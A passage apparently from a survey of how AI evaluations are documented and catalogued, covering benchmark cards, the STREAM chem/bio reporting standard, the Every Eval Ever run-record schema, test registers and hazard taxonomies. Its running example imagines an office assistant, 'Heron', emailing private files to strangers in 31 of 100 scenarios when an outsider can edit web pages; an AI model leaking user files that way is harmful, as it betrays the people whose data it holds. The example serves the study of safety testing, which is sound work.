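Hofmann and colleagues show how a card can pass this check and still mislead. Suppose a source describes a benchmark as mainly in English and Spanish, with some questions about Portuguese. A card that lists only "Portuguese" as the language is well supported by the source but omits the two main languages. They suggest a separate completeness check as future work. The paper describes the workflow but doesn't measure how often its cards are right.

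The check is also limited for fields that are judgements, because the evidence comes mostly from people who built or host the benchmark. If a paper presents its benchmark as a test of honesty, a card that repeats the claim should score close to 1. The check can confirm that the paper makes the claim, but not that the benchmark measures honesty.

Automatic drafting reduces the number of blank fields. *MetaGAI* (2026), a benchmark for systems that write cards, notes that an earlier such system made documentation more complete. But a language model can fill a field reliably only if someone has written the information down. *Automatic Model Card Generation Using an LLM* found that the software left considerably more sections empty when it no longer had the model's paper to draw on. Automatically drafted cards already supply the benchmark descriptions for Evaluation Cards, a public site, according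 to EvalEval's *Data sources & structure*.

### Eval Factsheets

Bordes and colleagues at Meta wanted one questionnaire for every kind of evaluation, from image recognition to conversations that a language model grades. Theirs has 27 questions across five dimensions, some mandatory and some recommended.

| Dimension | What it covers | Example of a field |
|---|---|---|
| Context | Who made the evaluation, when and for what purpose | Research, model selection, development or deployment |
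| Scope | Which abilities and properties it tests | Safety, fairness, robustness |
| Structure | Where the data comes from and how it is organised | Fixed questions or ones that change over time |
| Method | How a run works | Whether the judge is a person, a program or a model |
| Alignment | Whether the results are reliable and valid | Known limitations, agreement between judges |

"Alignment" here means how well a test measures what its designers want it to measure, which is close to construct validity. It does not refer to aligning AI systems with human values.

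The factsheet uses fixed categories where BenchmarkCards mostly uses free text. Size, for instance, is "small" below 1,000 samples and "medium" up to 100,000. These categories make it easy to filter a collection, for example to find safety tests that need no access to a model's internals. The factsheet's questions about judges also fill a gap in ML-Schema, which had no place for a judge model's version and prompt.

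Even with predefined categories, a factsheet can misclassify a benchmark. One of the three sample factsheets describes MT-Bench, a test of conversation, as a set of 80 questions, but classifies its design as dynamic, a "continuous arena with periodic updates". That description seems to belong to Chatbot Arena, which the factsheet lists separately as a similar benchmark. Someone filtering for fixed question sets would miss MT-Bench.

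Bordes and colleagues intend one factsheet to serve many model cards, which would refer to it instead of repeating it. This is efficient if readers follow the reference, but the next standard was written on the assumption that many wouldn't.

### STREAM: a standard for reports on chemical and biological risks

*STREAM (ChemBio)* (McCaslin, Alaga and colleagues, 2025) sets out what a company's model report should disclose when the company uses a benchmark to judge whether a model could help someone make a chemical or biological weapon. The standard has 28 criteria in six categories. McCaslin, Alaga and colleagues consulted 23 experts from governments, companies, universities and civil society.

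| Category | Criteria | One thing it asks for |
|---|---|---|
| Threat relevance | 3 | The scores that would rule a dangerous capability in or out |
| Test construction, grading and scoring | 9 | Who or what graded the answers, and how well graders agreed |
| Model elicitation | 3 | Which safeguards were active during the test |
| Model performance | 3 | The uncertainty of the score and the number of runs |
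| Baseline performance | 5 | How human experts did, or why there is no such comparison |
| Results interpretation | 5 | The evidence that would have changed the conclusion |

Elicitation is the effort testers make to get a model to show its full ability, for instance by trying different prompts or giving it tools. A low score after little elicitation is poor evidence that a model is harmless. The last category also includes questions about the company, such as how many days its safety team had to consider the results before release and whether anyone on the team disagreed with the conclusion.

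Each criterion has a minimum requirement and a longer list of requirements for full credit. A report scores 1 if it meets the minimum and all or most of the rest, 0.5 if it meets only the minimum, and 0 otherwise. For example, on the uncertainty criterion, a report that gives a score of 47.3% with a 95% confidence interval of 42.1% to 52.5% meets the minimum and scores 0.5. If it adds that the figures come from ten full runs, it scores 1. A report that mentions the ten runs but gives no measure of uncertainty scores 0 because it doesn't meet the minimum.

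McCaslin and colleagues give credit only for information in the model report itself, because they want outsiders to have all the evidence in one place so that they don't miss any. If a benchmark's own paper describes how human experts performed and the company's report does not repeat it, the report gets no credit for it. A company may, however, withhold dangerous details and keep its credit if it shows them to an independent body, such as a government AI safety institute, and that body vouches for them in the report.

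The pass mark is severe. Unless a report fully satisfies every criterion, McCaslin and colleagues don't consider it sufficient for independent scrutiny.

### Three frontier reports under STREAM

*What do model reports say about their ChemBio benchmark evaluations?* (Reed, McCaslin and Righetti, 2025) applies STREAM to three company reports that predate the standard: OpenAI's on o3, Anthropic's on Claude 4 and Google DeepMind's on Gemini 2.5 Pro. All three were published in spring 2025 and were unusually detailed for the time. Reed, McCaslin and Righetti also co-wrote STREAM.

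Two analysts independently graded most of the evaluations and wrote down their reasons. One analyst made the first assessment of the Gemini report. All three authors then met to settle disagreements, by majority vote if necessary, and sent the results to the companies for comment. The study counts 23 criteria, while the standard has 28, probably because some are alternatives. For example, a test with human graders doesn't need to meet the criteria for automatic graders.

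| Report | Evaluation | Criteria met at least partly |
|---|---|---|
| o3 | ProtocolQA (laboratory protocols) | 11 of 20 that applied |
| o3 | Long-form questions on biological risk | 8 of 22 |
| Claude 4 | Its best-reported evaluation | 11 of 23 |
| Gemini 2.5 Pro | Its best-reported evaluations | 5 of 19 |

These counts treat partial and full credit alike, so the STREAM scores would be lower. Reed and colleagues also combined the best grade that any evaluation in the reports earned on each criterion. A report with these grades would have met 16 of the 23 criteria at least partly, eight of them fully, and would also have fallen well short of the pass mark.

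No report met the remaining seven criteria. Reed and colleagues single out three of them: an example question from the test, a full account of elicitation, and the evidence that would have overturned the company's conclusion. A company may withhold an example question because it could reveal something dangerous or leak into training data, or elicitation methods because they are trade secrets. Reed and colleagues reply that a company can black out the sensitive parts of a question, publish just one, and show the rest to an outside body.

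One of their case studies shows how an omission can change what a reader concludes. OpenAI's o3 report used the Virology Capabilities Test, in which a model troubleshoots laboratory work. In the version OpenAI used, the model picks one correct answer, and both o3 and its predecessor o1 scored 59%. A reader would conclude that the newer model was no better at virology. The test's makers recommend a harder version, in which the model must identify every correct answer. On that version, o3 scored 44% and o1 scored 35%. OpenAI stated which version it had used, and the makers published their recommendation only after the report came out, but the report lacked a warning that the easier version might not distinguish between strong models.

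The Gemini report had a different gap. It compared the new model only with earlier Gemini models, which the new model somewhat outperformed. When Reed and colleagues added published scores for human experts, Gemini was ahead on three of the six tests and plausibly level on the others. The virology comparison is rough because the experts had taken the harder version of the test. Even so, roughly matching experts is a more worrying result than slightly outperforming earlier models.

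People who helped write the standard assigned the grades, and they acknowledge that reasonable observers could grade some items differently. Newer models have since replaced all three. The study is best read as a record of reporting before STREAM that later reports could be compared with.

### Filled boxes and good tests

A company can get a high score on a reporting checklist by describing a bad test well. McCaslin and colleagues concede that a report can score full marks under STREAM even if its evaluations are "highly flawed", and they warn against using the standard to judge whether a model is safe.

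Their main reply is that disclosure lets outsiders find the flaws. For example, the second laboratory's test of Heron used mostly harmless requests. STREAM covers a different kind of test, but the representative example it requires would have exposed this problem at once. Someone competent would still have to read the report. A chart of STREAM grades would not reveal the problem, because the laboratory would earn credit for including the example.

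There is also good evidence that authors fill the boxes with empty phrases. Rao and others, cited by Hofmann and colleagues, found that only 14% of model cards mentioned risks and that 96% of those descriptions were identical. McCaslin and colleagues tried to prevent this by asking narrow questions, such as what experience the question writers had and whether someone independent had reviewed the answer key. Almost any sentence would answer a broader question, such as whether the report describes how the test was developed. Stock phrases don't answer the narrow questions, though a company could still answer them misleadingly.

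Narrow questions take more work to answer. Partly for that reason, Ghosh, Reuel and colleagues (2026) chose a "permissive" standard in *Evaluation Cards*, so that a record is useful even with gaps. McCaslin and colleagues believe the burden is small, because many of their criteria need only a few sentences from people who have already run the test.

Another remedy is to include a section on the card for a test's faults. *MERCI Cards* (2026), a format for high-stakes uses of language models, records what the team configured, what the system scored, what was wrong with the measurement and what the team did about it. Leaving the section on measurement problems blank would look suspicious, whereas in most formats an evaluation with no stated faults looks good.

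Researchers could test whether any of these designs helps readers. *EvalCards* (2025), another proposal for reporting evaluations, suggests giving people short and long versions of a report and checking whether they can find the test conditions and recognise unsupported claims. It also suggests measuring how much work each version takes to write. Neither the STREAM paper nor the study of the three reports tested readers in this way.

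## Records of evaluation runs and registers of evaluations

Software can search and compare thousands of run records, whereas people read cards and checklists one at a time. Every Eval Ever is a schema for run records and a public database of them. The EvalEval Coalition, a group of researchers from universities, companies and non-profits, launched it in February 2026. According to IBM Research's *Bringing a common language to AI evaluation*, the work began with a workshop at the NeurIPS machine learning conference in 2024 and followed the open design process behind Croissant.

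Batzner and colleagues collected structured comments from about 40 researchers and informal comments from about 110. They included a field in the schema only if at least one harness or published result already reported it, most contributors thought it necessary for interpreting or reusing a score, and other evaluators could probably supply it. These rules kept the schema realistic, but they also favour facts that evaluators already report over those that readers want.

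### The five parts of a record

| Part | What it records | Some of its fields |
|---|---|---|
| Source metadata | Who produced the result, and whether the contributor ran the test or copied the figure from a paper or leaderboard | `source_type`, `evaluator_relationship` |
| Model information | Which model it was and how the testers reached it | `id`, `inference_platform`, `inference_engine` |
| Generation configuration | The settings that shaped the model's output | temperature, maximum number of tokens |
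| Evaluation results | Each score and how to read it | `score`, `lower_is_better`, `score_type` |
| Data for each test item (optional) | Prompts, answers and scores one by one, in a companion file | `input`, `output`, `messages` |

An inference platform is a remote service that runs the model, while an inference engine is software that runs it on the tester's own machines. The schema separates them because the same model can give different answers depending on the provider or engine version.

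Suppose an outside group, Rowan Lab, repeats the leak test on Heron's office assistant with 100 scenarios instead of 50. The assistant emails a private file to a stranger in 31 of them. In shortened form, Rowan Lab's record would look like this:

```
{
  "schema_version": "0.2.2",
  "evaluation_id": "office-leak/heron/1780000000",
  "retrieved_timestamp": "1780000000",
  "source_metadata": {
    "source_type": "evaluation_run",
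    "source_organization_name": "Rowan Lab",
    "evaluator_relationship": "third_party"
  },
  "eval_library": {"name": "inspect_ai", "version": "unknown"},
  "model_info": {"id": "wader/heron"},
  "evaluation_results": [{
    "evaluation_name": "office-leak",
    "source_data": {"source_type": "other"},
    "metric_config": {
      "lower_is_better": true,
      "score_type": "continuous"
    },
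    "score_details": {"score": 0.31},
    "generation_config": {
      "generation_args": {"temperature": 0},
      "additional_details": {
        "threat_model": "outsider can edit web pages"
      }
    }
  }]
}
```

The long number is when Rowan Lab created the record, in seconds since the start of 1970. The source type "other" means the scenarios are private.

This schema suits the leak test much better than ML-Schema did. It has a place for the judge model and its prompt, the tools the assistant could use, and the log of its actions. The log goes into the companion file as a series of messages and tool calls. The threat model still has no field of its own, so Rowan Lab had to make up a name for it and put it in `additional_details`, a space for anything the schema's designers did not plan for.

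### Why a score of 0.31 needs a direction

Batzner and colleagues explain the `lower_is_better` field with the example of a score of 0.31, which is good on a measure of toxic language but poor on a coding test that reports the share of problems solved.

Misreading whether a higher score is better or worse could reverse the conclusion of a safety test. If software ranks office assistants with the highest score first, Heron, which scored 0.31 because it leaked files in 31 of 100 scenarios, comes out above a rival that leaked in 4. With `lower_is_better` set to true, the software can put the rival first. If another laboratory ran the same scenarios but counted those in which the assistant kept the files private, the flag would be false and a score of 0.31 would mean 69 leaks.

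A reader can't infer the direction from the metric's name either. Heron's two scores of 85%, one on harmful requests and one on harmless ones, need opposite flags, although both records might call the metric "refusal rate". The schema stores the flag with each result, so each record can have the right value.

The flag does not record what a metric counts. The two laboratories that gave Heron refusal rates of 0.85 and 0.89 would agree that higher is better but still disagree about how to count the failed connections. The flag also has no suitable value for a measure whose best score is in the middle, such as a bias score that is positive when answers follow a stereotype and negative when they reverse it.

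### From a harness log to a stored record

Few evaluators would type such a record by hand, so Batzner and colleagues wrote converters for the logs of three harnesses: HELM, EleutherAI's lm-eval-harness, and Inspect AI, from the UK government's AI Security Institute. Inspect AI keeps a whole run in one log, while HELM spreads it over four required files and an optional fifth. EleutherAI's harness records a flag called `higher_is_better`, which the converter has to invert. Other contributors have added converters for public leaderboards, including RewardBench, which has a safety section.

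The design requires unknown settings to appear as missing, never as default values, but the converters don't always follow this rule. If a HELM log gives no time for the model's responses, the converter uses the retrieval time as the evaluation date. If an item in a log from EleutherAI's harness has no numerical score, the converter enters 0 and marks the answer wrong. Someone who reads only the score and the correctness flag could mistake a missing score for a failure, much as Heron's failed connections could be mistaken for harmful answers.

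The contributor then submits the record as a pull request, which is a proposed change to a shared repository. A validator checks that the required fields are present, that each value has the right type and that the files listed in the record exist. It doesn't check whether the values are correct, so if Rowan Lab had set `lower_is_better` to false by mistake, the record would still pass.

A core maintainer reviews the submission and merges it. After that, nobody may edit the result. To correct an error, a contributor files a new record, and the maintainers add a note to the old one identifying its replacement. They can also mark a record as retracted and give a reason, but they don't delete it. Anyone who based an analysis on the faulty record can therefore still repeat that analysis.

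When two methodologically valid results differ, the maintainers accept both and do not decide which is right. Both LLaMA 65B scores therefore count as valid records, and the harness field shows why they differ. If a developer contests a result, the maintainers can mark it as disputed and invite the developer to submit another result. No dispute had tested these rules when Batzner and colleagues described them.

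Changes to the schema go through a public proposal and discussion. The maintainers decide by consensus, or by majority if they can't reach one, and record dissenting views in the change log. Each record stays valid under the schema version it was filed in, so a program that reads the whole database may have to handle several versions.

### The database in May 2026

On 4 May 2026 the database covered 22,235 models and 2,273 benchmarks, with results from 31 reporting formats. It held roughly 230,000 results.

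These totals probably overstate its breadth. The list of the 25 most tested models has separate entries for "Claude-3.5-Sonnet" and "Claude 3.5 Sonnet", and for "Gemini-2.5-Pro" and "Gemini 2.5 Pro". It also has an entry for "Human". IBM Research notes that many of the benchmarks are variations on popular ones.

The research-paper website alphaXiv is the source of 71% of the records in Every Eval Ever. OpenML also grew mainly through bulk uploads by a few groups. None of the 25 benchmarks with the most runs in Every Eval Ever is mainly a safety test, so the database is so far much more useful for comparing general ability than safety.

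Batzner and colleagues estimate that repeating all the runs would cost about $221,000 at a mid-range model's prices. They assume 1,000 short questions per evaluation and add 60% for a second model that grades the answers. This comes to $0.96 per evaluation, which they multiply by 230,000. With a very cheap model and no grader, the same method gives about $4,000. The estimate leaves out agents and repeated runs, which cost far more, but it also assumes somebody would want to repeat every run.

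### Easy to contribute to, harder to analyse

Three design choices made it possible to gather so many results in a few months, and each leaves work for people who use the results.

OpenML requires a link to an existing task and program, but the Every Eval Ever schema accepts partial records, such as a bare score from an old paper that didn't report its settings. As a result, most Every Eval Ever records lack details as basic as the temperature. Analysts who need those details can filter out the incomplete records, but this may remove most of the database.

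Each run gets its own random identifier. Batzner and colleagues decided against building the identifier from the model, benchmark and settings, which would have let copies of the same run share an identifier. They did so because no fixed list of settings reliably identifies a run, and a list that was too short would have merged different runs.

The drawback is that copies accumulate. Suppose Rowan Lab files its own record of the leak test, and two other people copy the score, one from a leaderboard and one from Rowan Lab's paper. The database would then hold three records of one run, and a researcher who averaged them with a single result from another group would give Rowan Lab's run three times the weight of the other group's. The validator warns of likely duplicates but doesn't reject them. Batzner and colleagues plan to supply software for finding duplicates under common definitions. Until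 then, each analyst has to choose a definition, and two analysts may count different numbers of runs in the same data.

Facts that have no field of their own in the schema go in `additional_details`. Contributors can keep information that a stricter format would lose, but they name the entries themselves. Rowan Lab wrote "threat_model", and another group might write "attacker" or describe the attacker in a sentence about the prompt. A search for all tests with an outside attacker would miss some of them. This matters more in safety work than elsewhere, because some of the facts without their own field are needed to interpret a result.

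### Where users found the schema too loose or too tight

The EvalEval Coalition's *Review summary* lists 79 open comments on version 0.2.2 and no resolved ones. The count includes replies, so there are fewer than 79 separate problems. The summary also includes points from a discussion in July 2026.

Several commenters ask for stricter rules. The harness field accepts any text, and contributors who used no standard harness have filled it in many different ways. One reviewer suggested "custom" for these cases and another preferred "unknown". The two words mean different things, since a laboratory that wrote its own harness knows what it used.

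A more serious complaint is that averages are recorded in the same way as individual results. The entry "Mean win rate" in one HELM collection summarizes other scores but has the same structure as the results of individual benchmarks, so the reviewer's software relies on guesswork to tell them apart. Another reviewer cited a multilingual test whose database entries include a score for each language and a score across all of them. Someone who took the mean of every entry would count each language twice.

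Reviewers found other parts of the schema too narrow. It assumes one model per record, so it has no good way to describe a system that passes each request to one of several models. The maintainers plan to support such systems in a later, more modular version. The field `evaluator_relationship` records whether the evaluator developed the model, but not whether the evaluator created the benchmark, which can also be a conflict of interest.

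That field is also unclear when a website republishes other people's scores, because it could describe the website or the original evaluator. If a company tests its own model and an independent website copies the score, a label based on the website would make the company's claim look like independent evidence. A proposed fix bases the label on the original evaluator and names the website separately, but the maintainers had not merged it when the summary was written in July.

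Drupal, an open-source system for building websites, is an example of adoption by an outside project. Four of its AI projects were working on evaluations without a shared format, and a Drupal planning document proposed Every Eval Ever for the results. The developers first planned to put their own metadata in a new top-level field called `x_drupal`. Drupal's tracking page for this work explains that version 0.2.2 rejects any top-level field it does not define, so they moved the metadata to `additional_details`. The change was a small inconvenience for Drupal but a bigger problem for other users, whose software will not be able to interpret Drupal's entries.

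Another concern in the planning document is that conversion could drop the confidence interval that one of the projects calculates for each pass rate, which would weaken the comparison between harnesses. The schema has fields for uncertainty, so Drupal's converter only has to fill them.

A trial dataset Drupal published in May 2026 contains 17 programming-task results in this format. Claude Haiku 4.5 attempted the same six tasks twice, failing one the first time and passing all six the second time. The summary table labels the tasks B01 to B06 for the first run and 1 to 6 for the second, so software that matched tasks by label would count twelve tasks instead of six. The table also lists 3 input tokens per task for the first run and more than 1,800 for the second, which suggests that tokens were counted differently or the prompts were different. Although both runs are in the shared format,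 a person still has to work out how comparable they are.

Drupal's evaluation module now includes an exporter for these records, which is off by default. A second Drupal package, *ai_proving_ground*, can return its grades in the same format to an outside harness such as Inspect AI.

### Inspect Evals becomes a register

A run record describes one past test. A register is a public list that shows where to find the code and data needed to run a test on a new model. Rowan Lab's run record names a test called "office-leak" but does not provide the means to run it.

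Inspect Evals, a collection of tests for the Inspect AI harness, began in May 2024. The UK AI Security Institute wanted it to reduce duplicated work, because organisations had been building their own private versions of the same benchmarks with little peer review. The project distributed contributors' code as one package, and users could run any test in it with a single command.

By 2026 the Inspect Evals package held more than 120 evaluations. On 8 May 2026 it stopped accepting code for new ones. Contributors now keep their code in an outside repository and submit a small YAML file (a plain-text list of fields and values) that points to it. Inspect Evals' *About the Register* gives two conflicts as the reason for the change.

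The project could not make its tests both stable and easy to use in one package. Fixing the exact version of every software library a test depends on keeps the test reproducible. But two tests may need different versions of the same library, and a single installation can't include both. Giving every test its own isolated environment would solve this but make the tests more awkward to install and run.

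Maintaining quality conflicted with making it easy to contribute. If the maintainers thoroughly check every test before accepting it, contributors face long delays and the work grows with each submission, but without those checks users can't tell which tests are reliable.

Helm, a tool for packaging server software (unrelated to Stanford's HELM), had similar problems earlier. Its packages began in one shared repository, which grew too large. They are now in separate repositories, with a central website for finding them.

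An outside repository must meet four requirements to enter the register:

1. It declares Inspect AI as a dependency, so that installing the test also installs the harness.
2. It marks each test with the label `@task`, which, according to UK AI Security Institute's *Components*, registers the test so that people can run it by name.
3. It contains a file called `pyproject.toml`, which describes a Python project and what it needs.
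4. It pins its external assets, meaning that it fixes the version of any outside data or files it uses.

The YAML file gives the test's title, description and maintainers, and a 40-character identifier for the exact saved version of the code. If the authors change their code, the register still points to the old version until somebody submits a new identifier. This protects users from unnoticed changes, but not from an author who deletes the repository. The old package did not have this weakness because it contained the code.

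Automated checks confirm that the file is complete, the repository is public and the identifier exists. For new entries and major changes, Anthropic's model Claude then reviews the code to check that each test can run, that the description matches the code, and that the code won't steal passwords or mine cryptocurrency. A maintainer can overrule Claude.

None of the listed checks covers whether the test measures what its name implies. Inspect Evals used to require contributors to follow its guidelines on validity and scoring, but these are now optional for the register. According to the Inspect Evals user guide, users will get information on how closely each entry follows the guidelines, so that they can judge for themselves. An entry can also include scores, and its author can choose any metric names for them. Changing only these scores doesn't trigger Claude's review.

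The new system resolves the first conflict fairly well because each test now has its own installation. For the second conflict, it mostly moves checking from a few maintainers to many users, and a user who wants to know whether a model is safe may be poorly equipped to do it.

Generality Labs, a London non-profit, maintains the old package, which remains available. As of *inspect-evals 0.30.0*, only approved contributors can change its code, and others are asked to report faults by uploading logs.

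### One name, several implementations

A register gives every test an identifier, but a benchmark can have more than one. The UK AI Security Institute's *Evals*, a catalogue from June 2026, combines Inspect Evals with a second registry called Inspect Harbor. SWE-bench Verified, a set of 500 software problems, and Frontier-CS appear in both. Frontier-CS has 238 problems in one registry and 172 in the other, which leaves out the research problems. A score reported on "Frontier-CS" could be from either version.

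The entry for RExBench, which asks agents to extend published research, compares a converted version with the original. On one of its two tasks, the same agent and model succeeded in all three runs of the converted version and in two of three runs of the original, a difference that could easily be due to chance. Few entries in the catalogue report such a comparison, although it is the obvious way to check whether two implementations can share a name.

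The identifiers `inspect_evals/frontier_cs` and `inspect_harbor/yanagiorigami_frontier_cs` would prevent a repeat of the LLaMA confusion if evaluators put them in their papers and run records. Every Eval Ever has no required field for such an identifier. A contributor can enter it as the evaluation's name, but can also enter "Frontier-CS" instead.

### OpenAI Evals and Hugging Face Community Evals

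OpenAI and Hugging Face have run registers on different principles.

| Register | What an entry consists of | State in late 2026 |
|---|---|---|
| Inspect Evals | A YAML file that points to a fixed version of an outside repository | In beta, open to new entries |
| OpenAI's open-source Evals | A YAML file, with the test data in the same repository | Not covered by OpenAI's shutdown notice |
| OpenAI's hosted Evals platform | A test that a customer builds and runs on OpenAI's website | Read-only from 31 October, with shutdown scheduled for 30 November |
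| Hugging Face Community Evals | A YAML file inside the benchmark's own dataset | Work in progress; Hugging Face must approve each benchmark |

The name "OpenAI Evals" refers to two things. The open-source version is a repository to which outsiders could contribute tests. According to a copy of its guide hosted by Spice AI, contributors add a YAML file to a registry folder and put the data in a neighbouring folder. OpenAI would not accept contributions that kept their data in cloud storage. Each test therefore stayed together with its data, whereas Inspect Evals now deliberately keeps them apart.

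On 3 June 2026, OpenAI's *Deprecations* announced that the hosted platform, a commercial product, would shut down, and gave customers until 30 November to move. OpenAI (2026) recommends Promptfoo, an open-source testing tool, and explains how to rebuild each test there from its data, prompts, models and scoring criteria. Customers who had kept their tests only on the platform had to translate them or lose the ability to run them.

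Hugging Face launched Community Evals in February 2026 because, according to Hugging Face's *Community Evals*, scores in model cards, papers and evaluation platforms did not agree. The system combines a register of benchmarks with simple run records. Each benchmark has a YAML file that describes the test, and InfoQ's *Hugging Face Introduces Community Evals for Transparent Model Benchmarking* (2026) reports that the file's format is based on Inspect AI's. The models' repositories hold the scores, which Hugging Face gathers into a leaderboard for each benchmark.

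Benchmark files vary in how much they specify. The file for Humanity's Last Exam, a set of 2,500 expert questions, includes the instructions to the model and names the model that grades the answers. It therefore fixes much of *P* and *E*, as well as *D*, in the formula from Berriche and colleagues. The file for a mathematics competition need only give a name, a description, a task and the harness.

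Hugging Face requires only the dataset, task and value for each score. It has no field for whether lower is better, so Rowan Lab's 0.31 would appear there without the flag readers need to interpret it.

The EvalEval Coalition has built a converter that sends results from its database to Community Evals. It turns each record into one of these short entries and links to the full version, where readers can find the flag. It first checks for existing scores for the same model and task, and reports a conflict if it finds a different one. The coalition's *Cross-post Every Eval Ever results to Hugging Face* lists four supported benchmarks, which cover general knowledge, science, expert questions and school mathematics, and none of the four is a safety test.

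When a score is disputed, Every Eval Ever keeps both results and marks the dispute. On Hugging Face, anyone can propose a score for any model, and it appears on the model's page as a community result. However, *Evaluation Results* states that the model's author can remove a disputed score by closing the proposal. A benchmark's maintainers can also hide a model from their leaderboard. These powers help against spam and fabricated results, but they also let a developer remove, for example, an outsider's finding that its model leaks private files. This is a serious drawback in a source of safety evidence.

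The two projects use "verified" differently. On Hugging Face, it means that Hugging Face's own computing service produced the score with Inspect AI. On the EvalEval Coalition's site, it means that an organisation submitted the result through its official account. If Heron's developer tested the model privately and submitted the score through its official account, the score could be verified on the EvalEval site but not on Hugging Face.

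## Taxonomies of AI hazards and safety tests

A register shows where to find a test called "office-leak", but a school choosing a chatbot has broader questions, such as whether the chatbot might encourage self-harm. Answering them from a collection of results requires sorting the tests by the danger they concern, and hazard taxonomies supply the classes. *AILuminate* (Ghosh, Luger and colleagues, 2025) follows the OECD in defining a hazard as a potential source of harm, and risk as a combination of an event's probability and the severity of its consequences.

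### The twelve hazards of AILuminate

AILuminate is a safety benchmark for chatbots from MLCommons, the consortium behind Croissant. The official test sends a chatbot 1,000 confidential prompts for each of 12 hazards and measures the share of unsafe responses.

| Group | Hazards |
|---|---|
| Physical | Violent crimes; sex-related crimes; child sexual exploitation; suicide and self-harm; indiscriminate weapons |
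| Nonphysical | Intellectual property; defamation; nonviolent crimes; hate; privacy |
| Contextual | Specialized advice; sexual content |

Contextual hazards are harmful only in some uses. A company that runs an adult service can leave out the sexual content category, but one that makes a children's app would want it.

An MLCommons working group drew up the first version of the taxonomy in ten weeks. According to *Introducing v0.5 of the AI Safety Benchmark from MLCommons* (2024), the group reviewed more than 25 existing taxonomies and 50 safety datasets, interviewed 12 experts from civil society, and refined its definitions by writing prompts to fit them. Most other hazard taxonomies also start from categories. *The Responsible Foundation Model Development Cheatsheet* (2024) describes an alternative in which red teamers, people who try to make a model misbehave, create their own categories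 and researchers standardise them afterwards.

A French version of the benchmark followed in February 2025, as insideHPC's *MLCommons Releases AILuminate LLM v1.1 with French Language Capabilities* (2025) reports. MLCommons now lists safety tests in English, French and Chinese, as well as a separate jailbreak benchmark. The number of hazards is still 12.

The taxonomy sets a written boundary between acceptable and unacceptable responses for each hazard. For example, a chatbot may describe nerve gas but may not help anyone make it. In the specialized advice category, a response on a medical, legal, financial or electoral matter needs a disclaimer, and raters don't check whether the advice is true. The score therefore mostly measures whether the chatbot adds a disclaimer, although the category's name suggests a test of whether advice is sound. A chatbot passes if it recommends the wrong dose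 of a medicine but suggests seeing a doctor, and fails if it gives the right dose without a warning.

AILuminate also counts each unsafe response under the hazard category of its prompt. Ghosh and colleagues give the example of a defamation prompt that leads to a response that contains no defamation but helps with a nonviolent crime, which lowers the chatbot's defamation grade. A category score is therefore the share of prompts in that category that lead to an unsafe response of any kind.

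### Sorting risks by origin and by effect

IBM's AI Risk Atlas is much wider in scope, covering job losses, plagiarism and poor documentation as well as harmful answers. It sorts risks by where they originate. *AI Risk Atlas* (Bagehorn, Brimijoin and colleagues, 2025) describes four categories: input, inference (the model's operation), output, and non-technical. IBM has since added a category for agents, according to *AI Risk Ontologies for the EU AI Act Compliance* (Golpayegani, Pandit and colleagues, 2026). The Atlas grew out of a white paper by IBM's AI Ethics Board, and its entries come from research, real incidents and experts.

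Two of the risks in the Atlas concern testing itself. "Incorrect risk testing" means using a metric that measures the wrong thing, and "unrepresentative risk testing" means using inputs unlike those the system will meet in practice. The laboratory that tested Heron's resistance to misuse with mostly harmless requests is an example of incorrect risk testing.

IBM's companion software, Risk Atlas Nexus, links the Atlas to other taxonomies. A user describes a planned use, such as a medical chatbot that assesses symptoms, and a language model picks out the relevant risks from the user's chosen taxonomy (Vejsbjerg, Nair and colleagues, *Risk Atlas Nexus*, 2026). The software then shows each risk's definition, related risks in other taxonomies, and any linked benchmarks and protective measures. It comes with nine taxonomies. IBM's *AI Atlas Nexus Quickstart*, which uses the software's newer name,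 shows a total of 556 risks. Vejsbjerg and colleagues report 5,700 visits to the online demonstration and positive informal feedback, which suggests interest in the software but doesn't show whether the language model picks the right risks.

To compile the MIT AI Risk Repository, Slattery, Saeri and colleagues searched for published frameworks and copied out the risks in each (*The AI Risk Repository*, 2024). The March 2026 version of the paper covers 1,725 risks from 74 frameworks. The database has been at version 4 since December 2025, when the MIT AI Risk Repository's *Repository Update* (2025) announced nine new frameworks and about 200 new risks.

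Slattery and colleagues classify each risk twice. Their causal taxonomy covers whether a human or an AI system causes the risk, whether the outcome is intentional, and whether it occurs before or after deployment. Their domain taxonomy sorts risks by effect into seven domains with 24 subdomains:

1. discrimination and toxicity
2. privacy and security
3. misinformation
4. malicious actors and misuse
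5. human-computer interaction
6. socioeconomic and environmental harm
7. AI system safety, failures and limitations

The team built each taxonomy by starting from an existing one, using it to code a sample of risks, changing the categories that didn't fit, and repeating this until the categories were stable. The domain taxonomy started from six areas of risk that Laura Weidinger and colleagues had defined for language models in 2022. None of these areas suited security attacks, competition between developers or failures of AI safety, so the team added categories for them.

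The repository helps separate risks that share a name. Slattery and colleagues point out that "privacy" can mean that a model leaks personal details from its training data or that a government uses AI to watch people. Their taxonomy puts leaks under "privacy and security" and surveillance under "malicious actors and misuse".

### Classes for biological tests and safeguards

The Frontier Model Forum, an industry body whose members build the most advanced AI models, published a taxonomy of biological safety evaluations in December 2024. It classifies tests rather than hazards, sorting them by method and by what they examine. The taxonomy draws on experts inside and outside the member companies.

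The three methods are benchmarks, red-team exercises and controlled studies. In a red-team exercise, people probe the model interactively, often by simulating an attack. A controlled study compares people who have the model with people who have only other resources, such as internet search. The tests examine scientific knowledge, scientific reasoning, hazardous biological knowledge, or the ability to carry out the work automatically. Any of these can also be a safeguard evaluation if the testers leave the model's safeguards on.

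These distinctions matter because a label such as "biological risk" could cover all of them. A knowledge benchmark measures what a model can answer, while a controlled study gives more direct evidence of whether the model would help someone do something dangerous. Of the 18 public reports the Forum lists, 12 used benchmarks, six used red-teaming and six used controlled studies, with six reports combining two methods.

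Frontier Model Forum's *Preliminary Taxonomy of Frontier AI-Bio Misuse Mitigations* (2025) does the same for safeguards. It sorts them by function:

- limiting what a model can do, for instance by removing dangerous material from its training data
- training it to refuse
- detecting misuse and intervening
- controlling access
- helping governments and others to defend themselves

It also distinguishes safeguards inside the model, in the surrounding system, and in society. A run record could use these classes to show which safeguards a score covers. If Heron refuses 85% of harmful requests on its own and a filter blocks most of the rest, the record would list the refusals under the model and the blocked requests under the surrounding system.

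The Forum calls the taxonomy preliminary, and it would need some revision before it could serve as a controlled vocabulary. The class for detecting misuse is called "Detection and Intervention" in one place and "Monitoring and Intervention" in another. It includes "context-aware access control", although access control has its own class.

| Taxonomy | What it classifies | Classes | Latest version |
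|---|---|---|---|
| AILuminate | Prompts and chatbot responses | 12 hazards in 3 groups | 12 hazards since v1.0, with languages added |
| IBM AI Risk Atlas | Risks, by origin | 5 categories | Extended to agents since March 2025 |
| MIT AI Risk Repository | Published descriptions of risks | 7 domains, 24 subdomains; 3 causal factors | Version 4, December 2025 |
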